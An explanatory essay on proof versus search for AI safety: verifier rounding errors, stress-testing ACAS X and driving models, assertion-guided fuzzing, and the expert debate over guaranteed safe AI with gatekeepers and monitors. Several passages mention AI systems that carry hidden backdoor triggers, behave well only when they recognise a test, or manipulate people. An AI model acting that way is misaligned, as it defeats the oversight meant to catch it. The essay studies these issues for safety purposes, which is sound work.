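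Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated error and restored the original coefficients when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. Rounding in the verifier can therefore make a proof wrong. A correct proof about the mathematical network can also fail for the deployed one, which may round differently, much as the proof about the loop that adds 3 failed on a 32-bit machine.

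In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another, so they published two sets of results. For the first, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification with no margin of error when they replayed it. For the second, they allowed an error of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV came first under the strict rule, with 190 proofs for 200 queries, but came last under the tolerant rule, because 19 of those proofs then counted as false.

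The tolerant results are more believable. The strict ones also include 29 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN for the same 200 queries, so at least 19 queries must have been counted as both proved and refuted. For larger networks, NNV has a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its errors.

α,β-CROWN had no known errors under either rule. This is reassuring, but other tools could expose its false proofs only by finding counterexamples it had missed, and no tool found more. Kaulen and colleagues name a stronger check as a long-term goal, which is to require each verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. SAT solvers already do this when they produce refutations.

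### The distance to language models

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it. But the queries varied in difficulty, and some allowed only one pixel to change. A verifier has fewer ambiguous neurons to split when the network has few inputs or the query permits only small changes.

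Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. They multiply computed values together and use functions that aren't piecewise linear, so Reluplex's method doesn't apply. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that branch and bound works for any network whose outputs can be bounded. It therefore still applies to transformers, but making the bounds tight enough is difficult.

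Researchers had to simplify the two vision transformers in the competition considerably. The models had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. The models classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each colour value could change by at most one step on the 255-step brightness scale. α,β-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 queries unsolved, but the designers had already removed the queries that were easy to prove.

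GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either of these transformers. Text is an obstacle as well as size, because a word can't change by a small ε the way a brightness value can, and two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. An engineer would also need a formula for the failure. "The score for 'turn' is at least 0.6" is easy to write down, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the answer helps someone build a weapon".

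The sentence classifiers avoid these problems by leaving the language model out of the proof. Their designers suggest using a small verified network to screen inputs before they reach a larger system. The proof would cover the small network's decisions within the chosen boxes, but not whether a harmful request falls inside one of them or what the larger system does with the inputs it receives.

For the language models themselves, search is the practical option. A gradient attack only has to run the network and compute gradients, which developers already do during training, so it is feasible on networks far too large for any complete verifier. Testers can also have another language model write prompts and revise them based on the answers, which requires no access to the tested model's weights. Search reasons less about each input than verification does and can handle much larger targets, just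 as fuzzing can handle much larger programs than symbolic execution.

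## Simulation studies: world models and safety specifications used for testing

A verifier can prove which advice a collision-avoidance network gives, but avoiding a collision also depends on how quickly the pilots react and how the aircraft respond. Guaranteed safe AI therefore needs a model of both the network and its surroundings. Engineers have searched such models for failures for years, mostly without trying to prove safety.

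### Three parts and a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by the combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, and the verifier establishes how far the AI system satisfies the specification within that model.

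The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. It doesn't matter how the developers built the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it. The paper includes Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's programme at the British research funder ARIA, in this family of agendas.

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model is a set of traffic scenarios. Engineers could write the scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes with random elements. Monitors in the car check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

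Dalrymple and colleagues include testing in their scheme, but they don't rank it highly. They put verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the lowest levels are no guarantee at all and various kinds of ordinary testing. The rest are:

| Level | Method |
|---|---|
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, which chooses new inputs based on the system's responses |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states |
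| 6 | Probabilistic search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much is left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They call level 4 "a form of automated red-teaming" and write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They accept that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, finds real failures that developers can fix. But they point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They still recommend investing in the less demanding methods too, since nobody knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

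The world model and the specification are useful at any of these levels. If an engineer replaces the prover with a fuzzer, the fuzzer searches for failures using the world model as its simulator and the specification as the oracle for whether a run has failed.

### Scoring a near miss

An oracle that only answers "pass" or "fail" gives a search no direction. Signal temporal logic (STL), a language for specifications about quantities that change over time, can give a number instead. The *robustness* of a run is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules:

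- The robustness of "distance ≥ 2" is the distance minus 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two values.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over a period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose a robot follows a cart through a warehouse. It starts 7 metres behind, and both move at 4 m/s. The cart brakes to a stop, and the robot starts braking at 2 m/s² one second after the cart does. The world model consists of these facts and the equations of motion, and the only unknown is how hard the cart brakes. The specification is "always stay at least 2 metres apart", so the robustness of a run is the lowest value of (distance − 2) during that run.

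| Time | Distance, cart brakes at 2 m/s² | Margin | Distance, cart brakes at 4 m/s² | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7 m | +5 | 7 m | +5 |
| 1 s | 6 m | +4 | 5 m | +3 |
| 2 s | 4 m | +2 | 2 m | 0 |
| 3 s | 3 m | +1 | 1 m | −1 |

The robot has stopped by 3 seconds, so the robustness is +1 for the gentler braking and −1 for the harder braking, which makes the harder braking a counterexample.

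An optimiser can find a counterexample without access to the equations. It tries a braking rate of 2 and gets +1, then tries 2.5 and gets +0.2. Harder braking evidently lowers the score, so it tries 3 and gets −0.33, a counterexample. A pass/fail oracle would have returned a pass for both of the first two runs, so the optimiser would have had no information about whether to raise or lower the braking rate.

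A prover would use the equations, which give a robustness of 8/b − 3 for braking rates b from 2 to 8 m/s², so gentler braking leaves more room. If the world model limits the cart's braking to 2.5 m/s², a verifier can prove that the robot always stays at least 2.2 metres away.

### Falsification tools and their contest

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two established tools for this kind of search, both rely on robustness scores, as *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) explains. S-TaLiRo starts with a random input signal, runs a model in the simulation software Simulink, and looks for the run with the lowest robustness.

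The standard score depends on a single moment, so a robot that comes too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stays there for a minute. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes a variant of the logic that averages over time, and reports that S-TaLiRo performed considerably better with it on automotive examples.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has included a category for falsification tools since 2017. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes its early rounds. One benchmark is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In one version, the tool chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards,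 the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so its robustness, the margin below the limit, is about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and violates the specification by 0.2.

The competition compares tools by how many simulations they need, because each simulation can take a long time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model choose the inputs. Their tool gives the model the names of the signals, the results of earlier runs, and when each run came closest to a violation. The tool needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools on 14 of 21 specifications. On six of them, it usually found a violation on the first attempt.

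A language model has an advantage here because it can use the fact that more throttle makes a car go faster, while a numerical optimiser has only ten unlabelled numbers to work with. But the benchmarks are public and some are years old, so they may also have been in the model's training data. In 2019, a tool called falsify had already succeeded on its first simulation for some benchmarks, although only after a training phase.

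For simple enough world models, one tool can provide both proofs and counterexamples. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a verifier for systems that follow linear equations. Its developers tested it on benchmarks from the 2022 competition, writing two specifications for each system, one that the system satisfies and one that it violates. The verifier answered correctly every time in under a minute, on systems with up to 1,000 state variables, and returned a failing run for each violation. Such a tool can't handle the car with the gearbox, because a system that changes gear doesn't follow a single set of linear equations.

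### Stress-testing ACAS X

A search for the lowest score may return a failure that would practically never happen. For example, another driver can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no control system can prevent every such crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the *most likely* failures. It tests prototypes of the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, which instructs pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry.

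The simulator ran the actual ACAS X software in a modelled airspace. For two-aircraft encounters, the starting positions and the pilots' intended manoeuvres came from a statistical model of American air traffic, which was based on nine months of radar data according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022). The simulated pilots obeyed each instruction perfectly after a delay of three to five seconds, and the sensors had no noise.

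The search earned a large reward for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It lost points in proportion to the distance between the aircraft if they missed, and for every unlikely event along the way. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complicated to control piece by piece, so the search chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. It therefore needed no access to the internals of ACAS X.

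| Search | Encounters searched | Encounters with a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 25 |
| Two aircraft, ACAS X fails but TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 10 |
| Two aircraft, TCAS fails but ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 22 |

In some failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction. One pilot was told to climb while above the other aircraft, but had dropped below it by the time he responded, so he climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and followed the same climb rate, so they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess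 the remaining risk.

The search steers each encounter towards a near collision, so the 18% in the first row doesn't measure collision risk. Estimates of that risk came from ordinary random simulation. In one set of almost six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was about 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS. Falsification showed how the remaining failures happen, but it couldn't replace these statistics. When a search ended without a near collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

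### Dangerous traffic from a learned world model

Engineers can write equations for a braking cart, but not for how other drivers behave. Developers of self-driving cars therefore increasingly use world models trained on recorded traffic. Waymo, for example, has taken a recorded drive and simulated it along a different route, according to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026).

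Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, use such a model to turn safe scenes into dangerous ones:

1. Take a recorded scene in which nothing went wrong.
2. Find the vehicle whose behaviour is keeping the scene safe, such as one that is waiting at a junction. When two paths cross, each candidate's score is its speed relative to the test car, divided by the gap between their arrival times plus half a second. At 10 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds, the score is 5.
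3. Have the world model generate a new future in which that vehicle heads for the crossing point and the gap shrinks towards zero.
4. Let all the other vehicles respond as the world model predicts.

The researchers tested CounterScene on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They generated 16 futures for each scene and kept the most dangerous. Over the last three seconds of ten-second simulations, the average collision rate was 22.7%. The researchers mainly compare this with 12.3% for CCDiff, which they call the strongest earlier method, although an older method, STRIVE, reached 15.3% with less realistic paths. On a second set of recordings, without retraining, CounterScene caused fewer collisions than CCDiff over shorter periods and only matched it after seven seconds, at 40.2%.

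Jing and colleagues measure realism mainly by how far vehicles stray from their recorded paths, and by this measure CounterScene was about 10% better than CCDiff in the ten-second simulations. But a vehicle can stay close to its recorded path and still behave as no driver would. The car under test also appears to follow the world model's predictions, so the collisions don't show how any particular driving system would cope. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing debate about whether large generative models are genuine simulators or only produce plausible scenes.

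### Specifications that an agent infers

In all these studies, somebody had to decide what counts as a failure. Most software has no written specification beyond "don't crash". *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer one. When its agent judges a piece of code secure, it must write the assumption behind that judgement into the code as an assertion. A fuzzer then tries to break the assertion. If it succeeds, either the code has a bug or the agent misunderstood the code and must correct the assertion.

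One example is a vulnerability in Little CMS, a library that converts colours. A pixel format and its colour space should have the same number of channels, such as three for red, green and blue. A wildcard value gets past the check that appears to enforce this. A malicious file can then declare 13 channels where the colour space has one, and the program later reads past the end of a 4-byte buffer.

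An agent that reads only the check may conclude that the code is secure. If it has to write "the two channel counts are equal" as an assertion, the fuzzer only needs to make the counts differ, which is easier than causing a crash. For some numerical assertions, the tool also gives the fuzzer a measure of how close a run came to a violation, such as the difference between a length and its maximum. This measure serves the same purpose as a robustness score.

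Luo and colleagues report that Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Team Atlanta's contest-winning system. The comparison used known vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge and recent public reports, with a limit of four hours per challenge. The range is wide, and Code-Augur's developers ran the comparison themselves. The 22 new vulnerabilities the tool found in open-source projects are better evidence, because the projects' maintainers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

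Assertions that the fuzzer fails to break are not proven, but they remain in the code and can catch later mistakes. A wrong specification does little harm as long as the fuzzer can expose it. A prover given the same specification might prove that it cannot be satisfied, or prove a property nobody needs.

### When the world model is wrong

A systematic weakness of falsification is that its search for failures also finds errors in the simulator. Suppose a bug in the warehouse simulator lets the cart stop instantly. The robot then hits it, so the distance falls to 0 and the robustness to −2, compared with −1 when the cart brakes at 4 m/s². An optimiser that minimises robustness will therefore favour this impossible case.

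Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A planner therefore tends to exploit errors that make the world look safer than it is, while a falsifier exploits errors that make it look more dangerous.

Searching for likely failures helps only if the model's probabilities are right. In some of the near collisions found in the ACAS X study, one aircraft was flying level and suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Pilots rarely do this, partly because ACAS X warns them about nearby traffic before it gives any instructions. The simulator left out the effect of those warnings, so Lee and colleagues concluded that such cases are even rarer than their model predicts.

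The usual reply is that a counterexample can be checked. An engineer who doubts the simulator can have a real cart brake as hard as possible in front of a real robot. If the robot keeps its distance, the counterexample was false and the simulator is inaccurate. A proof within a wrong model is harder to check this way. Suppose the verifier proved that the robot stays 2.2 metres away, assuming that the cart never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², but an empty cart can brake at 4 m/s². The robot will then stop only 1 metre away. Replaying the braking rates covered by the proof would not reveal the error, because the robot keeps its distance at all of them.

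*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes an unsafe action appear certified. Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to allow for such errors. In a simple example, they suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A specification proved for n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The main difficulty is determining ε. If it is one in a thousand, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% probability that the specification holds.

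Falsification is no better than proof at finding failures that the model leaves out. If the simulator limits the cart to 2.5 m/s², no search will test 4 m/s², and a search that finds nothing can give the same false assurance as a proof. Replaying counterexamples corrects a model only when it is too pessimistic, because a model that is too optimistic produces no counterexample to replay.

Replay is also expensive and sometimes too dangerous. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that flight tests during development cover only a few scripted encounters, in which the aircraft can stay safely apart. Nobody will fly the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found. The flight tests still matter because they reveal problems with the design and the testing methods. For an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, developers might be able to replay only the early steps of a predicted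 failure, with the system cut off from anything it could damage.

Monitoring, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, can catch some errors that proof and search both miss, if the system detects them in time and has an adequate backup. In the warehouse, a monitor could detect that the cart is braking harder than the model allows. When the robot reacts, one second after the cart began to brake, it is 5 metres from the stopped cart and still moving at 4 metres per second. To stop 2 metres short of the cart, it would need emergency brakes that slow it at about 2.7 m/s², a third stronger than those in the proof.

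## The expert dispute over guaranteed safe AI: proof or search

Proofs, simulated searches and monitors all depend on some model of the world. Experts disagree about whether such a model could ever support a useful proof about an advanced AI system. The main exchanges took place between 2023 and early 2025, when nobody had a convincing demonstration, so the evidence is mostly argument.

### The case for proof

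Proof is probably the only way to keep control of AI systems more capable than people, according to Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They argue as follows:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
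2. A sufficiently powerful AI system may well find that way.
3. If the system is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.

The first step holds for a finite system that someone has fully described, since checking every state would itself be a proof. But the step is about whether a proof exists, and a proof can exist that nobody has found. Christakis and Godefroid had no proof for ANI files longer than 110 bytes, but that didn't show that a longer file could break the parser. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) treats this proposal as one strategy within guaranteed safe AI.

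*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives more practical reasons for not relying on tests. An adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. A system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. Developers also have to repeat a thorough evaluation for each new system, whereas they could reuse a specification and a verification method.

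Until recently, the obvious reply was that the proofs would take too much work. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to change this, because finding a proof is a search problem and checking one is easy. One proof checker is about 300 lines of Python. Search also gets much easier if the prover can split a proof into parts. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol has two possible values, there are about a trillion candidates. If the proof can be split into two independent lemmas of 20 symbols each, there are only about two million. This reduction depends on choosing the right lemmas, much as a proof about a loop depends on finding the right invariant.

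Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would control the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. In a comment on a later post, Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" that sits between an AI system and the world. The system has to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper blocks any action whose proof fails, so nobody has to verify the neural network itself.

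This design is more like Amazon's policy checker than SAGE, because its users would rely on the proofs. If such gatekeepers came into use, they would routinely produce proofs. Neither side of the dispute makes this comparison, which is an inference from how the older engines were used.

### Where the difficulty goes

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof within a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. Gatekeepers avoid the need to verify the weights, but someone must still show that the world model is accurate enough.

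Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His examples include the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked its software for internal bugs, but had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, quotes and answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

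Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. In the case of the warehouse robot, if the engineer doesn't know how hard the cart can brake, she can allow for everything up to an instant stop. The robot travels 4 metres before it reacts and 4 more while braking, so it has to follow 10 metres behind the cart instead of 7 to stay 2 metres away. The proof no longer depends on the cart's brakes, but fewer robots fit in the aisle.

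In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls "risible" the claim that models of this kind can be both sound and informative for the problems that matter. The warehouse has an obvious worst case, but nobody has proposed a comparable bound on how a person might respond to a persuasive message.

Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short ones could be enough if the system has a simple backup controller. Suppose the robot approaches a shelf at 4 m/s and must stop at least 2 metres from it. The backup brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 4 metres to stop, so it has to take over at 6 metres or more. Before each half-second step, a checker works out where the robot would be at the end:

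| Distance now | Distance after the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 7 m | The AI controller continues |
| 7 m | 5 m | The backup takes over and stops 3 m from the shelf |

The engineer doesn't need to understand the AI controller, but she does need to know where the shelf is and how well the brakes work, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to those facts. The method also requires a safe state to return to. A robot can return to one by stopping, but there is no such state to return to once a message has persuaded its reader.

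Hatfield-Dodds argues that planning for monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because a proof holds only under its assumptions, and a monitor checks those assumptions. Intel's Core i7 team relied on both proofs and monitors.

### Three meanings of a safe DNA machine

The most heated example concerns machines that make DNA, which a terrorist might use to produce a virus. The two sides partly talk past each other because they have different specifications in mind:

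- **The machine makes only DNA that is harmless to people.** This is how Hatfield-Dodds reads the 2023 proposal, and he says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.
- **The machine makes only sequences on an approved list.** Omohundro says this is what he and Tegmark meant. A biosafety board would draw up the list.
- **The machine makes nothing that could help a virus enter a human cell.** Ammann suggests checking each viral protein against the proteins on the surface of human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

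The sceptics' reading was reasonable, because the 2023 paper says that biochemical design systems would refuse designs that weren't "provably safe for humans". The approved list is a much more realistic specification, and it seems feasible to prove that the software follows it. But then the board decides what is safe, and the proof shows only that the software follows the board's list. Someone must also prevent physical tampering.

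Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but describe current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann partly concedes that the method's scope is limited. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and secure infrastructure, which would be harder for a hostile AI system to attack.

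She also wants to use the method to contain AI systems that might manipulate people. She proposes requiring each answer to come with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system can then give that answer or refuse, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. This would work for "list the prime factors of 91 in increasing order", whose only answer is 7 and 13, but not for "write a business plan". One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work this restriction would still allow, and the published exchange contains no estimate.

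### Would they accept the tools for testing?

Nearly everyone in the dispute would use formal tools to help with testing, and Hatfield-Dodds already does. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library that he says about a million developers use. A developer states a property that should always hold, and the library searches, mainly at random, for an input that breaks it. It can also call an SMT-backed verifier. Hatfield-Dodds, who was offered co-authorship of the guaranteed safe AI paper, says he likes the idea of formal tools that extend current practice.

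On the other side, Dalrymple and colleagues also support testing. They expect quick partial successes to be useful even if the ambitious proposals fail. Ammann wants AI to produce counterexamples that expose gaps in a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro are the least satisfied with search. They regard passing an evaluation as necessary but not sufficient.

Dickson says he would find the claims much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates. The experts still disagree about whether stronger guarantees are achievable, and whether anything weaker would protect people from a very capable adversary.

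### How far the precedent transfers

Neither side examines the record of SAT solvers and fuzzers in any detail, so the comparison here is an inference from that record.

The precedent applies best when specifications are partial and models are approximate. A tester can check every run against a property such as "the agent never sends data outside the company", even though that property doesn't define safety. The proposals also allow for rough models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from 0 to 5 and puts a trained black-box simulator at level 1. CounterScene's traffic model appears to be this kind of simulator, and it was good enough to generate collisions for testing, though not to prove that a car is safe.

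It also helps if engineers can replay failures. If the predicted failure is an AI agent deleting files, they can replay it in an isolated copy of the computer system and confirm the counterexample as easily as one of SAGE's crashes. They can't do this if the predicted failure is an epidemic.

Rare failures weaken the case for random search, but not necessarily for search with a solver, as the x + 3 function showed. Deliberately hidden failures are harder to find. If a cryptographic hash protects the trigger, even a solver is unlikely to find it, and a proof about the whole network would probably be infeasible. A gatekeeper could still block the harmful action if the specification covered it.

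Proof is more valuable when a failure can't be undone, but it is no easier to produce. Developers of an AI system that could cause a catastrophe may want a proof for the same reason Intel did, but they may not have the detailed specifications and clear boundaries that made Intel's proofs possible.

Provers and solvers both need a formal definition of harm, so both methods have a problem without one. Testers can still ask people or other models to judge the answers. Search then continues without the formal engines, so we can predict little from the engines' history.

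The same could happen if language models find most failures without a solver. The concolic engine was already a minor part of the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge. If models take over the search, proof may become the main reason to keep the older engines. In a related argument about security, Ammann says that a tool for finding bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, while verified software could end the contest between them. The audits suggest that verified software would not end the contest entirely, since attackers could still exploit flaws in the unverified code and the specifications.

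### Language models that write proofs

Verified code has three parts, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains using a program that looks for a number in a list. A simple version could look like this:

- **Implementation:** go through the list from the start, return the position of the first match, and return −1 if there is none.
- **Specification:** if the result is −1, the number isn't in the list. Otherwise, the number is at the position returned.
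- **Proof:** mainly an invariant, which is that none of the elements checked so far is a match.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measures how often language models can produce verified programs. The models had to fill in missing code and proofs, and they received the verifier's error messages for a fixed number of repair attempts, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The results count a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it:

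| Language | How it checks proofs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An SMT solver does much of the work | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | An SMT solver does much of the work | 44.2% |
| Lean | The model writes out the proof steps | 26.8% |

The combined scores overstate how well any single model did. GPT-5, the best on the 2,166 Verus tasks, solved 30.9%. The table doesn't show that Dafny is a better language, because Verus proofs have to deal with machine arithmetic, including the overflows that broke the proof about adding 3, while Dafny's numbers are mathematical integers. The models probably scored low on Lean because they had trained mostly on mathematical proofs.

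Progress has been fast. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate for automatic verification, a separate measure, rose from 68% to 96% in a year, and describes work on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. These are an advocate's figures, but the 2025 benchmark scores are now more likely to understate than overstate what models can do. By April 2026, AI agents had written and verified the compression library lean-zip. Training can also continue without people marking the answers, because the verifier automatically accepts or rejects each attempt.

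Making proofs easier to produce changes the balance between proof and search most where a good specification already exists. Encryption standards provide such specifications, as the record of HACL* suggests. When engineers translate an old program from C to Rust, the old program can serve as the specification. The new program will then share the old one's mistakes unless the engineers add further requirements, such as the absence of memory errors.

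Elsewhere, most of the work shifts to writing the specification. Suppose someone omits the first half of the list program's specification, so that it requires only that any position returned must hold the number. A program that always returns −1 satisfies this, and a model could prove it correct in seconds. The title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on code that language models write and verify, describes this problem.

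Search can help here. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. For the list program, a solver could return the list [5] with target 5 and result −1. The short specification allows this result but the full one forbids it, and an engineer can see at once which is right. So even if machines write all the proofs, counterexamples may remain the best way for people to find out what they have specified.

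This is much harder for a specification about harm, because people may disagree about the example. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but doubts that it will help enough with modelling and specification before dangerous systems arrive. The benchmarks can't settle that question because they test only whether a model can satisfy a specification, not whether the specification is good.

### What would settle it

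Some of the disagreement should be testable within a few years. Supporters point to projects funded by ARIA and others. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration and mentions a bet he might lose. The first four predictions below follow from the participants' arguments, and the last is an inference from the history of the older engines.

| Prediction | Source | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
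| AI makes verified software routine | Tegmark and Omohundro | Benchmark scores approach 100%, but few widely used programs come with proofs |
| AI helps experts build sound models of complex physical systems | Ammann | Projects produce proofs, but field data keep violating their models |
| Drones and DNA machines don't get strong safety guarantees in the near term | Dickson | A commercial machine has a proof of physical safety that outsiders can check, and it withstands determined attacks |
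| Explicit software doesn't match machine learning at what it does best | Hatfield-Dodds | Engineers replace a leading neural network with verified code that performs as well |
| Guaranteed safe AI projects mostly yield failures found and specifications corrected | Inference from the older engines | Operators deploy AI systems because of proofs, and drop much of their testing as Intel did |

A proof that a DNA machine follows an approved list would support Omohundro's version of the proposal, but it would not refute Dickson, who doubted that the DNA itself could be proved harmless. A verified messaging app would be good evidence that AI has made proofs easier to produce, but only weak evidence about world models, because its correctness depends mostly on software.
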